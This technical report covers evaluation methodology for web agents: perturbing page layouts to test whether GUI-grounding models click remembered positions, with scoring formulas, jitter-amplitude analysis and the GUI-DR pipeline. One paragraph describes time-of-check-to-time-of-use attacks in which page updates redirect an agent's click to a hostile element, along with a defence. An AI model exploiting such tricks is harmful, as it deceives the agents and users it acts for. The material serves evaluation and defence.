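# Moving and resizing page elements to test whether web agents depend on fixed positions

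## What the test asks and why fixed screenshots cannot answer it

A layout perturbation test measures how much a web agent depends on page elements being in their usual places. A web agent is a program, normally built around a language model that can read images, that carries out browser tasks such as filling in forms and following links. The tester moves or resizes some elements on a page without changing the task, then runs the agent on both versions. If the agent does worse on the altered page, it may have clicked where a button usually is instead of where it was on that page. It may also have failed for another reason, and much of the work of designing such a test goes into distinguishing these causes.

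### From instruction to click

At each step, the agent receives an instruction, such as "click Submit", and a view of the page. The view can be a screenshot of the viewport (the visible part of the page), text from the DOM (Document Object Model, the browser's tree of page elements), or both. The viewport's size in pixels sets the range of possible coordinates. The element the agent should act on is the target, and GUI (graphical user interface) grounding means finding the target's location on the screen from the instruction. Every later action depends on getting this location right, so grounding errors compound over a task, as Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) point out in *GUI-Perturbed*.

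The agent gives its action in one of two forms. A coordinate action gives a point on the screen, such as click (640, 400), measured in pixels across and down from the top left corner. An element handle identifies the element by an identifier in the page's code, its visible label or a selector (a short expression that picks out elements in the DOM). With a handle, the browser software works out where the element is at the moment of the click, so moving a button doesn't affect the click as long as the handle still finds the button. With a coordinate action, the model has to produce the position itself, so it can click the wrong place if it relies on where the button usually is.

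Coordinates also come in different units. Some models give them in pixels, others in normalised coordinates, which are fractions of the image's width and height or whole numbers on a fixed scale such as 0 to 1000. Even pixel coordinates may need converting if the screenshot was resized. Wang and colleagues resized every screenshot so that both sides were divisible by 28 before passing it to the models. Under that rule, a 1280 × 800 screenshot would become 1288 × 812, and an answer of (644, 406) would correspond to (640, 400) on the real page.

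Whether an element stays in "the same position" depends on the unit of measurement. When a window is widened from 1280 to 1600 pixels, a centred button moves from 640 to 800 pixels across, but its normalised position stays at 0.5. An agent that habitually clicks at a fixed fraction of the window's width would still click the button's centre after this change, unlike one that habitually clicks at a fixed pixel coordinate.

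To score a click, the tester compares it with the target's bounding box, the rectangle that the element occupies. If the box has its top left corner at (x, y), width w and height h, a click at (p, q) is a hit when

x ≤ p ≤ x + w and y ≤ q ≤ y + h.

The hit rate is the share of predicted clicks that pass. *ScreenHaystack* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scoring. One of its models returns a rectangle instead of a point, so the researchers take the rectangle's centre. They count any answer their software cannot parse as a miss. The rule is crude because a click one pixel outside the button counts the same as a click on the far side of the screen. For an agent that uses element handles, the scorer instead checks whether the handle refers to the target.

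### One screenshot, two agents

Suppose a sign-up page in a 1280 × 800 viewport has a Submit button 120 pixels wide and 40 high, with its top left corner at (580, 620). Agent A finds the word "Submit" in the screenshot and clicks the middle of the button, at (640, 640). Agent B ignores the screenshot and clicks (640, 640) whenever the instruction contains "Submit", because that is where Submit buttons were in its training data. Both clicks land on the button, so both agents get full marks on a benchmark that contains only this screenshot. More careful scoring can't distinguish them, because their outputs are identical.

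Suppose a 60-pixel banner now appears at the top of the page. The browser recalculates the position of everything below it, which is called reflow, and the button's top edge moves from 620 to 680. Agent A clicks (640, 700) and hits the button. Agent B clicks (640, 640) again, which is now 40 pixels above the button, and hits whatever is there. This is a stale click, meaning a click where the target was before it moved.

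No real model is as simple as Agent B. Training could plausibly leave a model with a tendency to favor certain positions, strong for some labels and weak for others, that mixes with what the model extracts from the image. Below, "remembered position" means this tendency, not a stored copy of a particular page.

Even a benchmark with a thousand different screenshots may not expose the tendency, because designers follow conventions. Li and colleagues observe that menus, toolbars, navigation panels and dialog buttons appear in some regions of the screen far more often than in others. If the benchmark's pages follow the same conventions as the training pages, guessing an element's usual position will often be right, and will raise the score where the image is ambiguous.

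Li and colleagues found direct evidence that a target's position affects current models' accuracy even when nothing else changes. They pasted the same few icons into real screenshots at each cell of a 40 × 40 grid and asked five models to click them. Every model had regions where it clicked the icon correctly less than 80% of the time. These regions covered about 8% of the grid for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and about 63% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model trained specifically to operate interfaces. They separately fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on synthetic pages, leaving out every example whose target fell in one area. Accuracy on a test set covering the whole screen was 77.4%, compared with about 95% when the gap ran along only the horizontal or only the vertical axis. Uneven training positions are therefore enough to produce uneven performance, but Li and colleagues do not claim that they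 are the only cause in released models, whose training data they could not inspect. A weak region is also not quite the same as a remembered position, because a model can be poor at finding things in the lower right corner without tending to click any other particular place.

Testers can solve the problem with fixed screenshots by using a matched pair, which is the same instruction on the same page, once with the layout unchanged and once with it perturbed. A layout perturbation is any controlled change to the position or size of elements that does not change the task. If the tester picks the change at random, it is called layout jitter, and its amplitude is the largest shift or size change allowed.

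The net drop is the hit rate on the unchanged pages minus the hit rate on the perturbed ones. The flip rate is the share of pairs whose outcome changed in either direction. An erratic agent can have a net drop of zero because its gains and losses can cancel out. Suppose an agent hits eight of ten targets on the unchanged pages, but on the perturbed pages it misses two of those eight and hits one it had missed before. Its hit rate falls from 80% to 70%, a net drop of 10 percentage points, but three of the ten outcomes changed, so the flip rate is 30%.

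Agents could be tested on live websites, which change by themselves. However, *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) notes that task content, interface state and running conditions often vary together on live sites, so if an agent succeeds on Monday and fails on Tuesday, the cause can't be identified. Controlled tests are recent and few. A survey of related work in *GlassGround* (2026) names three benchmarks that use controlled variation to test the robustness of grounding (ScreenHaystack, WinDeskGround and GUI-Perturbed). Between them, they vary target position, overlapping windows, layout, rendering and the wording of instructions, and only some of these changes involve movement.

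### Why elements move on ordinary pages

None of this would matter much if pages stayed put. They don't, and most of the causes are mundane.

Browser zoom rescales everything on the page. At 70% zoom, the Submit button above would shrink to about 84 × 28 pixels, and its centre would move from 640 to roughly 448 pixels below the top of the screen. A narrower window makes columns wrap and stack, and a larger font setting lengthens every block of text. Both push later content down. Scrolling moves the whole page within the viewport. Site owners also change their pages. Wang and colleagues mention redesigns, seasonal themes and A/B tests, which compare layouts by showing different ones to different visitors. Two users, or two runs of one agent, can therefore see different pages at the same address on the same day.

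Late-loading content, unlike the rest, can move elements while the agent is working. An advertisement or image that arrives after the first paint pushes the elements below it down, perhaps between the agent's screenshot and its click. According to Google's *Layout stability*, a guidance page for web developers last updated in May 2026, agents often rely on screenshots or coordinates, and unexpected shifts can make them miscalculate the position of a button or input. Agent A would miss in this situation too, because the layout changed after it had read the page correctly.

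### Randomised simulators and broken scripts

The idea of moving things around to see what a system has learned has two ancestors, one in robotics and one in software testing.

A precursor in robotics is domain randomisation. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a vision system in a simulator for use on a real robot. Simulated images never look quite like real ones, and a network can learn to rely on features peculiar to the simulator. They therefore varied the simulator so widely that the real world would look like one more variation. For every training image, they randomised the textures, lights and image noise, as well as the positions of the objects on the table and the camera's position, angle and field of view. The resulting network located simple geometric objects in real photographs to within about 1.5 cm on average.

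The 2017 system was an object detector, and its training randomised position as well as appearance, so it is closer to layout jitter than later accounts usually suggest. Those accounts tend to describe the method as randomising appearance so that a policy (the part of a robot that chooses actions) cannot memorise one simulator. Tobin and colleagues also report a failure like Agent B's. With poorly chosen learning rates, training often settled on a network that placed every object at the centre of the table. Under their squared-error loss, and with objects scattered evenly, the centre is the best answer available to a network that ignores the image.

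Wang and colleagues apply the idea to web pages for a different purpose. Tobin and colleagues randomised during training to make a network robust, whereas a layout perturbation test uses randomisation during evaluation to find out whether the network is already robust.

Software testers met the problem much earlier, because they automate browsers to check that websites still work. *Visual vs. DOM-Based Web Locators* (Leotta, Clerissi et al., 2014) sorts their tools into three generations. The first generation recorded the screen coordinates of each click and replayed them. The paper calls this approach obsolete because its scripts are fragile, and *PESTO* (Stocco, Leotta et al., 2014) adds that such scripts depend on one screen resolution and one window position. The second generation found elements through the DOM, using what testers call locators and this report calls element handles. The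 third searched the screen for a stored picture of the element.

Handles also break, but for different reasons. In Leotta and colleagues' example of a login page, the script finds the username field by its identifier, the password field as the second input on the form, and the login link by its text. All three handles still work if the whole form moves across the page. Renaming "Login" to "Submit" breaks the link's handle, and adding a new field before the password would make "the second input" refer to the wrong box. A handle like "the second input" also stores a position, but in the tree of elements rather than on the screen.

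Recorded web scripts often break when sites change. Hammoudi (2016), in *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?*, replayed recorded tests across 453 versions of eight web applications and logged 1,065 breakages. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, built scripts from human recordings made in 2023 on 120 popular websites and ran them on the live sites in late 2024. All 120 failed, and after repair 81.7% broke again within six months. The team had picked the longest task on each site, which makes failure more likely, and some scripts failed for reasons unrelated to layout, such as hard-coded dates. But a poor choice of locator contributed to 99 of the 120 failures. Chen and colleagues, who connect this problem to web agents, write that recorded scripts break mostly because locators change and pages get reorganised, and seldom because a site has removed a function.

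An agent that works from screenshots searches a fresh image at every step, like the third of these generations, but outputs bare coordinates, like the first. The fresh image should protect it when the layout changes. The layout perturbation test checks whether it does, or whether the agent behaves in part like a recording that repeats fixed positions. Coordinates also make errors harder to notice, because a click at a point always lands on something, whereas a handle that finds nothing usually produces an error that the agent or its operator can see.

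### What "spatial" can mean

Papers on GUI grounding use "spatial" to describe at least three different abilities or habits, and a layout perturbation test is meant to measure only one of them.

One is locating an element, which means turning "the Submit button" into a point that falls inside its box. A model can fail at this without having memorised any positions. *MVP* (2025) reports that adding a 28-pixel border to screenshots changed the predictions of GTA1-7B, another grounding model, by 193 pixels on average. A model that followed the page would have moved its click by about the width of the border, and one that relied on a remembered position would hardly have moved it. The 193-pixel average matches neither and looks more like instability, though a minority of very large shifts could have produced it. An unstable model of this kind will also do worse on perturbed pages, so it can easily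 be mistaken for one that memorised the layout.

Another is understanding relations such as "above" and "left of". A relational instruction identifies the target by its position relative to another element, as in "click the button above Email". A model may fail to follow such an instruction even on an unmodified page. Swapping two buttons can also change which of them is above Email, so the original instruction may have a different correct answer or none. An instruction that names the target directly is therefore safer for testing whether a model relies on remembered positions.

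The third is remembering an element's usual position, which is the habit the test is meant to detect. Wang and colleagues use "spatial reasoning" for the relational kind. In the same paper, they draw a separate conclusion from a drop in performance under browser zoom, that models encode absolute positions. Zoom shrinks the target as well as moving it, so part of such a drop could occur because smaller targets are harder to hit.

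Of the three explanations, only remembered position predicts that the wrong click will land at or near the target's old place. Late-loading content causes the same error in an agent that doesn't rely on remembered positions, so a tester who wants to isolate that habit has to keep the page still between the screenshot and the click.

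## Making the perturbed pages

To make a perturbed page, the tester must choose where to make the change, which operation to use, and whether to apply it before or after the agent takes its screenshot. Each choice affects what a drop in the hit rate can mean.

### Page code, pixels or a purpose-built app

Changing the page's own code gives the most control. The tester loads the page in a browser and edits its HTML or its CSS (Cascading Style Sheets, the rules that set size, color and position), and the browser draws the result. Text stays sharp, lines wrap naturally, and the tester can read the exact new bounding box of any element from the browser. Wang and colleagues chose this method because it lets them alter meaningful units such as buttons, which pixel edits do not. They work on saved pages, which stay the same between runs. But a saved page has no server behind it, so clicking Submit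 usually doesn't load the next page, and saved pages mainly suit tests of single clicks. A tester can inject the same edits into a live site, but the site's scripts may redraw the element and undo them, and the site may change between the two halves of a matched pair.

Editing the screenshot's pixels needs no browser, so it also works on desktop screenshots and existing image benchmarks. Voxel51's *synthetic gui samples plugins*, an add-on for the image dataset tool FiftyOne, converts screenshots to grayscale, inverts their colors, simulates color blindness and resizes them to common screen resolutions, while keeping the bounding boxes correct. None of these operations moves one element relative to the others. Adding a border of d pixels to the top and left of an image moves a point (x, y) to (x + d, y + d). Resizing the image by a factor s moves (x, y) to (sx, sy) but leaves the point's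 normalized coordinates unchanged.

Moving a single button by editing pixels is harder. Cutting it out leaves a hole that the tester has to paint over, and the rest of the page doesn't shift to make room for the button in its new position. A badly painted patch could itself affect where the agent clicks. Pasting a new icon onto the screenshot, as in ScreenHaystack, avoids the hole but doesn't test a button in its normal surroundings.

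A configurable test application is better for tasks with several steps. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides six small apps: a calendar, a messenger, maps, a to-do list, a shop and a code editor. The tester sets their data and appearance in text files. Each run starts from a fresh copy, and the scorer compares the app's complete state with the intended one, so it can confirm that "buy milk" is on the to-do list and that the agent changed nothing else. An instance needs less than 10 MB of memory, whereas full website clones in some benchmarks exceed 100 GB per site, according to Ullrich and colleagues.

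The ready-made variations in OpenApps are color themes, a hard-to-read font, and content changes such as longer descriptions or German text. None of them sets an element's position, though a longer description may push a button down by a distance the tester didn't choose. The apps are written in Python, so a tester could add a setting for margins or button order. Even then, the tests would cover a narrow sample of web design, because OpenApps has only six simple apps.

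### What each operation changes besides position

In the sign-up page example, the 120 × 40 pixel Submit button is centered at (640, 640) in a 1280 × 800 viewport. This version also has a Cancel button of the same size to the left, centered at (500, 640). The table shows how five changes affect Submit and what a click at its original center, (640, 640), would land on.

| Change | New center of Submit | New size | Now at (640, 640) |
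|---|---|---|---|
| Move Submit down 60 px with a CSS transform | (640, 700) | 120 × 40 | Empty background |
| Add a 60 px margin at the top of the page | (640, 700) | 120 × 40 | Whatever was at (640, 580) |
| Swap Submit and Cancel | (500, 640) | 120 × 40 | Cancel |
| Shrink the drawn page to 0.7 from its top left corner | (448, 448) | 84 × 28 | Content from below the old viewport |
| Set browser zoom to 70%, with the form still centered | (640, 448) | 84 × 28 | Content from below the old viewport |

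A **CSS transform** shifts an element after the browser has worked out the layout. The browser still reserves the element's old space, so its neighbors don't move. The element's size, style and place in the DOM also stay the same, which makes this the cleanest way to change position alone. But it leaves a gap, and the moved element may cover a link or be hidden by a container that clips its contents. The gap may also make the test too easy, because an agent with a mild tendency to click the old position can see that nothing is there.

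**Margins and size.** Changing a margin, or the height of an element above the target, makes the page reflow. The elements keep their order and most of their spacing, so the page still looks designed. But the reflow moves many elements at once, and some may leave the viewport. On the sign-up page, a top margin of more than 140 pixels would push the bottom of Submit out of view. Enlarging the target also makes it easier to hit, so resizing a neighbor is better if the aim is only to move the target.

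**Sibling order.** Siblings are elements with the same parent in the DOM, such as the buttons in one toolbar. Shuffling siblings of the same size changes which element is in each position but not the positions themselves. The target's old position then contains a plausible wrong answer, which is a harder test than leaving that position empty.

If every order of n siblings is equally likely, a random shuffle leaves the target in place with probability 1/n, which is half the time for two buttons. The tester should redraw those shuffles or record the pairs as unmoved, because otherwise they will dilute any effect. Shuffling the DOM also breaks element handles such as "the second input". In containers that support it, the CSS `order` property avoids this by rearranging elements on the screen but not in the DOM. Both methods can change the correct answer to a task that depends on order, such as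 "open the first result" on a page of search results.

Scaling the page down moves and shrinks the target and makes its label harder to read. At a scale of 0.7, the viewport can also show about twice as much of the page (1/0.7² ≈ 2.04), so the agent may have more elements to choose from.

The last two rows of the table show that "70%" can also mean two different layouts. Shrinking the drawn page multiplies every distance by 0.7. Browser zoom instead lays the page out as if the window were 1280/0.7 ≈ 1,829 pixels wide, so centered content stays centered and a responsive page may switch to more columns.

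Shrinking the text makes it harder to read and also reflows the page. Paragraphs take fewer lines, buttons sized to fit their labels shrink, and everything below moves up. How far the target moves depends on how much text is above it, so the tester can't choose the distance directly.

Applying a transform or swapping equal-sized buttons suits a test of remembered positions because these methods change the least apart from position. Changing margins is closer to what happens on real sites but has more side effects.

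### Before the screenshot or after it

If the tester applies the change before the agent takes its screenshot, the test measures perception. The new position is visible in the image, so an agent that reads the page correctly can click the right place.

If the button moves after the screenshot, for example because content loads late, even an agent that read the page correctly will click the old position unless something updates the coordinates first.

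In the Displaced Button task from *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026), a banner moves the button two seconds after the page appears, while the model is still working out its action. With Qwen3.8-27B, the original click failed in all 100 trials. When the software replaced only the click position with one from a newer screenshot, without running the model again, all 100 trials succeeded, so the model had chosen the right button each time. A tester who saw only the first result might conclude that the model had memorized the layout.

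Chen and Wang divide each step into four events: the environment changes, an observation reaches the agent, the agent's decision becomes final, and the application receives the action. If newer evidence arrives before the decision is final, the agent can still use it. If a button moves after the decision is final but before the click arrives, the agent can no longer revise its decision, and only faster delivery could have helped. Two agents with the same total response time can therefore fail for different reasons.

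Each agent had to pass a version of the task in which the page didn't change until the agent acted before it could enter the timing experiments. Tests of late layout changes need the same precaution. An agent that can't find the moved button on a still page will fail the late-change test too, and testers will learn little about timing from that failure.

The trigger for a late change also matters. If a script moves the button two seconds after the page loads, an agent that clicks within one second will hit it and one that takes five seconds will miss it, so the test partly measures speed. Moving the button right after the screenshot gives every agent the same sequence of events.

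Security researchers call the same gap TOCTOU (time of check to time of use) and study it because an attacker can exploit it. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes page updates that add, reorder or cover elements during the gap, so that a click intended for a harmless button activates something else. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) proposes taking a fresh screenshot just before each click and canceling the click if the screen has changed suspiciously. The scorer should record a canceled click separately from a click in the wrong place.

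Element handles usually remain valid after a late move, but list indices are less reliable. *PrecogUI* (2026), an agent that refers to elements by index, has to rebuild its list when a device rotates between portrait and landscape, because the old indices no longer apply.

To keep a live page still for a perception test, testers need to wait for fonts and images to load, stop animations, and then apply the change before measuring the target's box and taking the screenshot.

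### The GUI-DR pipeline

GUI-DR is the open-source pipeline that Wang and colleagues used to make the GUI-Perturbed dataset. It starts from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded human tasks on real websites that includes the pages as MHTML files, each of which stores a page together with its images and styles. Every GUI-Perturbed item tests one step of a recorded task, and the pipeline applies every change before the screenshot, so it measures perception. For each step and each variant, the published algorithm does the following:

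1. It opens the saved page in Playwright, a library that controls a browser from code.
2. It applies one of four variants: original (no change), style, precision or text shrink.
3. It finds the target on the altered page and records its new bounding box.
4. It finds the nearest interactive element, notes its direction from the target, and fills in two templates. One names the target directly ("Click on 'Submit' button") and the other is relational ("Click on the button above 'Email'").
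5. It takes the screenshot and stores it with the box and both instructions.

#### Style

The style variant picks a visual theme, such as neobrutalism or glassmorphism, injects the matching stylesheet and shuffles the DOM, which changes the order of buttons. Because appearance and position change together, the variant can't isolate the effect of either. The new colors may be responsible for a drop in the hit rate, while clearer buttons may have compensated for the movement if the rate stays the same. In *Domain Randomization for Computer Control*, an earlier report on the pipeline, Wang, Sikka and colleagues also mention removing elements, but the published algorithm doesn't include that step.

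Separating the effect of restyling from that of shuffling would take four versions of each page: original, restyled, shuffled, and both. If H is the hit rate, H(original) − H(shuffled) gives the effect of shuffling on pages with the original style, and H(restyled) − H(both) gives its effect on restyled pages. If the two differences are unequal, restyling changes how much shuffling affects the hit rate.

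#### Precision

The algorithm creates the precision variant with a single call, ScaleViewport(browser, 0.7), which the paper's text describes as 70% zoom. Neither the algorithm nor the text specifies whether the browser lays the page out again. In a companion report, Wang and colleagues describe the zoomed page as having the same layout, "Just smaller", which suggests but doesn't establish that the page is simply shrunk.

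Measuring the distances between several elements on a page before and after scaling shows whether the page has reflowed. Without reflow, every distance shrinks to 0.7 of its original value. Any other ratio means the page has reflowed, so the variant changes the arrangement of elements as well as their scale.

#### Text shrink

Text shrink sets each font size f to max(0.8f, 11) pixels. Text at 16 pixels shrinks to 12.8, but text at 12 pixels shrinks only to 11, because 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 is below the minimum. The change may therefore be slight on a dense page with small type. As written, the formula would also enlarge 10-pixel text to 11 pixels.

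Wang and colleagues say this variant preserves layout structure, but when they discuss training on it, they mention "associated changes in layout and font scale". Both descriptions can be true if the elements keep their order while their exact positions shift. In that case, the variant changes legibility and also moves elements by small, uncontrolled amounts.

#### The wording of relational instructions

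The pipeline chooses the neighboring element after altering the page, so the relational instruction stays true on each version, but its wording may change. For example, if the element nearest Submit is an Email field on the original page and a Cancel button after a shuffle, the agent receives "the button above 'Email'" for the first version and "the button to the left of 'Cancel'" for the second. If it succeeds on only one, the tester can't tell whether the layout or the wording made the difference.

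Direct instructions avoid this problem because they name the target the same way each time. Plain shrinking should mostly avoid it too, because it multiplies all distances by the same factor, so the nearest element stays nearest. The style variant is the most vulnerable to the problem. A tester who wants strict matched pairs can choose the neighbor on the original page and keep only changes that leave the relation true.

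### Checking that the task is still fair

A perturbed page is useful only if an agent that reads it correctly can still do what the instruction asks. The tester can check most of this automatically, using the browser's own record of the page:

- **Visible.** The target's box should lie inside the viewport. If the target has moved off the screen, the right action is to scroll, and a test that accepts only clicks will count it as an error.
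- **Clickable.** The browser can report which element is on top at a given point. At the target's center, and preferably at several other points inside its box, this should be the target or something inside it.
- **Unique.** No other element in view should fit the instruction. In one example from Wang and colleagues' companion report, UI-TARS-1.5-7B had to click "View Deal" for a particular flight and instead clicked a "View Deal" button in an advertisement on the zoomed page. The flight numbers in the instruction still identified one correct button, but an instruction that said only "click View Deal" would have had two reasonable answers.
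- **Instruction still true.** Words such as "above", "first" and "left" need checking again after every change.
- **Solvable.** A script can click the target through its element handle and confirm that the page responds as it did before the change. This needs a working application, since most saved pages can't respond. People can provide a further check, as in the study by Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, whose human participants completed every task under every perturbation.

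Running the whole pipeline once with a shift of zero also helps. The resulting screenshot and boxes should match the originals, and if they don't, the software is changing something the tester didn't intend.

GUI-DR relied on manual review for its test data. Reviewers checked that the target's box was correct and centered, that its text and surroundings were realistic, that the page didn't look extremely unrealistic, and that the instruction clearly identified one target. They accepted slight overlaps. They kept a step only if all four variants passed, which left 390 steps.

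Under this rule, every variant contains the same 390 steps, so a difference between zoom and text shrink can't come from their using different pages. But the rule can also favor pages that tolerate change. A shuffle is more likely to cover a button or make an instruction ambiguous on a crowded toolbar than on a page with one form and plenty of white space. If reviewers reject the toolbar because of its style variant, its usable zoomed version is removed too. The remaining pages may also be easier for agents, in which case the measured drop would be smaller than on ordinary websites.

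If each of the four versions passed 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about 41% of steps would survive (0.8⁴). The failures probably cluster on the same difficult pages, which would reduce the total loss but make the selection more uneven. Wang and colleagues don't report how many steps the reviewers rejected, or why, so the size of the bias is unknown.

The filter may also make the results more accurate. Some rejected pages have defects, such as a wrong bounding box or two identical targets, that would have lowered scores for reasons unrelated to grounding. But the same rule that removes impossible pages can also remove pages that are merely hard.

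To measure the problem, testers can log every rejection with its variant and reason, then calculate the drop for each variant twice, once on the pages where every version passed and once on all pages where the original and that one variant passed. If the second drop is clearly larger, the stricter filter was hiding part of the effect. Reviewers should make their decisions before they see any model's clicks, since they may be tempted to reject a page that a good model got wrong.

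Filtering with a model would bring that risk into the data. Wang and colleagues used the model Holo2-30B-A3B to select their training examples, but not their test set. A test set made only of pages that a model had already solved would leave out many of the failures the test is meant to find.

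## Setting the size and distribution of the jitter

A perturbed page can pass all of these checks and still fail to test whether an agent depends on fixed positions if the target hasn't moved far enough. If a button 40 pixels high moves down by 10 pixels, a click at its old center still lands on it, even when the agent ignored the screenshot. The jitter has to be large enough that a click at the remembered position misses. But very large changes crowd the page, push targets out of view and give the agent other reasons to fail.

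Before generating any pages, the tester has to settle these parameters:

| Parameter | What the tester decides |
|---|---|
| Shift (dx, dy) | How many pixels the target moves across and down, and how likely each distance is |
| Scale factor s | The number that multiplies widths and heights, and distances too if the whole page shrinks or grows |
| Share of elements moved | The target alone, the target and some neighbors, or everything |
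| Independent or joint movement | A separate shift for each element, or one shift for a whole group |
| Limits | How much elements may overlap, and whether any part may leave the viewport |
| Random seed | The starting number that makes the random generator repeat the same draws |
| Draws per page | How many perturbed versions of each page to make |

The examples below use made-up numbers rather than measurements. Most reuse the sign-up page, which has a 120 × 40 Submit button centered at (640, 640) in a 1280 × 800 viewport.

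### Units

The size of the jitter can be set in CSS pixels, which are the units in a page's code, or in device pixels, which are the dots on the screen. On a display with two device pixels per CSS pixel, a 60-pixel shift in the code moves a button by 120 pixels in a full-resolution screenshot. Browser tools have not always reported the same kind of pixel. Diaz De Tuesta (2025), in *Intent to Ship*, announced a plan to switch the rectangles in one of Chrome's layout measurements from device pixels to CSS pixels, so the same script may return different numbers in different versions of the browser.

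Resizing the screenshot for the model adds another conversion. After the resizing that Wang and colleagues used, the center of Submit is at about (644, 650). A tester who forgets to convert the model's answer back will click 10 pixels too low, halfway from the button's center to its edge. That error is as large as a small jitter.

A fraction of the viewport makes it easier to compare screen sizes. Moving Submit down by 60 pixels is a shift of 7.5% of the viewport's height, and the same fraction of a 1080-pixel-high viewport is 81 pixels. But neither unit tells the tester whether the target has moved clear of its old center. For that, the shift has to be compared with the target's own size:

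u = max(2|dx| / w, 2|dy| / h)

An element's old center is still inside its moved box whenever u is at most 1. Moving Submit down by 60 pixels gives u = 3, so a click at the old center misses by a wide margin. Moving it 60 pixels sideways gives u = 1, so the click lands on the edge, which still counts as a hit.

Dividing the jitter by the button's diagonal would hide the difference between the two moves, because both come to 0.47 diagonals. This method does look simpler, and Wang and colleagues use it for click errors in one of their secondary scores.

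### How far the target has to move

Suppose the tester draws dx and dy separately, each uniformly between −a and a. A stale click at the old center hits only if the target has moved by no more than half its width across and no more than half its height down or up. The allowed horizontal shifts cover a length w out of a possible 2a, and the vertical ones a length h out of 2a. The probability of a hit is therefore

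S(a) = min(1, w/2a) × min(1, h/2a).

For Submit, S(20) = 1. No shift of up to 20 pixels in either direction can expose an agent that clicks the remembered center. At a = 80 the two factors are 0.75 and 0.25, so S(80) ≈ 0.19. Other targets need different amplitudes:

| Target | a = 20 | a = 40 | a = 80 | a = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24 icon | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 120 × 40 button | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
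| 600 × 40 search field | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

A benchmark with many icons will therefore seem harder than one with many text fields, even with the same agent and jitter amplitude.

Since the hit rate of a stale click never quite reaches zero, "the smallest useful amplitude" depends on how many stale hits the tester will accept. Once a is larger than half the target's longer side, the formula simplifies to S = wh/4a², which gives

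a = ½ √(wh/S).

Limiting S, the chance that a click at the remembered position still hits the button, to 10% for Submit requires an amplitude a of about 110 pixels, and limiting it to 5% requires about 155. If 10 points of an agent's hit rate come from remembered positions, the expected drop from that cause is 10 × (1 − S) points, or about 8.1 at a = 80 and 9.2 at a = 120, so larger amplitudes reveal little more of the effect.

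Small amplitudes are still useful as a control. At a = 20, a click at the old center of Submit always hits, so a drop must have another cause, such as the kind of instability the MVP researchers saw when they added a 28-pixel border. The control is imperfect because agents don't always aim for the exact center. An agent that habitually clicks 15 pixels below it would miss 37.5% of the time at a = 20. The offset matters less at larger amplitudes. Once a is at least half the target's height plus the offset, the vertical factor is h/2a again, and the same is true horizontally.

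The formula applies only to actions that use coordinates. In StressWeb, for example, Bai and colleagues tell the agent to click elements by selector and to fall back on coordinates if selectors repeatedly fail, so even a 300-pixel shift may have no effect.

### Choosing the distribution and the limits

A uniform distribution wastes some draws on shifts near zero, and a normal distribution wastes more. A uniform shift with a = 80 has a standard deviation of about 46 pixels along each axis. Normal shifts with that standard deviation would leave the old center inside Submit 27% of the time instead of 19%. They also have no maximum, so the tester would have to choose a cutoff to give them an amplitude. The tester could instead move every target a fixed distance in a random direction. A 60-pixel move up or down makes every stale click on Submit miss, but the test doesn't measure the effect of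 other distances.

Changing a margin usually pushes content in only one direction. If the tester draws a top margin between 0 and a, the vertical factor is still h/2a, but nothing moves sideways, so S(80) rises to 0.25. Even if the margin range uses all 140 pixels of room below Submit, about 14% of stale clicks would still hit. A minimum margin of more than 20 pixels prevents these hits.

The target should move in every perturbed version. If the tester gives each element on the page an even chance of moving, the target stays in place half the time, and a stale click at a = 80 hits 59% of the time. The tester should apply the share of elements moved only to the target's neighbors.

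Shifting each of the target's neighbors separately breaks up the page's rows and columns. Shifting the whole form together keeps its parts aligned and prevents them from overlapping, but it also preserves the target's position relative to the other fields. An agent that finds the Submit button by looking below the last field could therefore succeed when the form moves as a whole and fail when its parts move separately. Either setting is acceptable as long as the tester reports which one produced the result.

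Limiting overlap also changes the distribution. Submit starts 20 pixels to the right of Cancel. At a = 80, 19% of shifts would move Submit more than 20 pixels left and less than 40 pixels up or down, making the two buttons overlap. Rejecting those shifts and drawing again lowers the stale-click hit rate from 19% to 15%, because many of the rejected shifts are short enough that a stale click would still hit.

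The edge of the viewport causes a similar problem once the amplitude exceeds the 140 pixels of space below the Submit button. If a shift would take the button out of view, drawing a new shift is better than stopping the button at the edge. At a = 160, stopping it at the edge would put 6% of the buttons flush with the bottom of the screen, where designers rarely put one and where the agent may be weak for unrelated reasons.

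With a few such rules, the formula is only approximate, so it is easier to score the target's old center on every accepted page as if an agent had given it as its answer. This baseline needs no model calls and automatically accounts for mixed target sizes, rejected draws and edges.

### When the page or the button changes size

Scaling the rendered page by s from its top left corner moves each element by (1 − s) times its distance from that corner, so the jitter is larger for elements farther from the corner. At s = 0.7, the Submit button moves 192 pixels left and 192 pixels up, while a logo in the top left corner barely moves.

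The old center (x, y) is still inside the shrunken box if

x ≤ sw / 2(1 − s) and y ≤ sh / 2(1 − s).

For a 120 × 40 button at s = 0.7, the limits are 140 pixels from the left edge and about 47 pixels from the top. If buttons of this size were spread evenly over the viewport, only about one in 400 would be close enough to the corner for a stale click to still hit it. Milder scaling leaves more buttons within reach of a stale click, since the limits grow to 540 and 180 pixels at s = 0.9. But Submit is so far down the page that even scaling to 96% makes a stale click miss.

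Real browser zoom also reflows the page, so these limits don't carry over directly. If the content stays centered and the columns don't change, the horizontal limit applies to the distance from the page's center line instead of the left edge. A click at the old coordinates would then still hit a button in the middle of a header after a zoom to 70%. If the number of columns changes, no simple formula applies, and the tester has to read the elements' new boxes from the browser.

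There is little room to enlarge pages. Submit's bottom edge is at 660 pixels, so a scale factor above 1.21 pushes it out of the viewport. A tester who wants shrinking and enlarging to be equally strong should pair a factor of 0.7 with 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43, not 1.3.

Scaling or rotating the button around its own center can't show whether an agent is clicking a remembered position, because the center doesn't move. Rotation also distorts the score. After a 10-degree turn, the upright rectangle that encloses Submit measures about 125 × 60 pixels, 57% more area than before. Clicks in the corners of that rectangle count as hits even though they miss the visible button.

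### Cumulative Layout Shift as a unit

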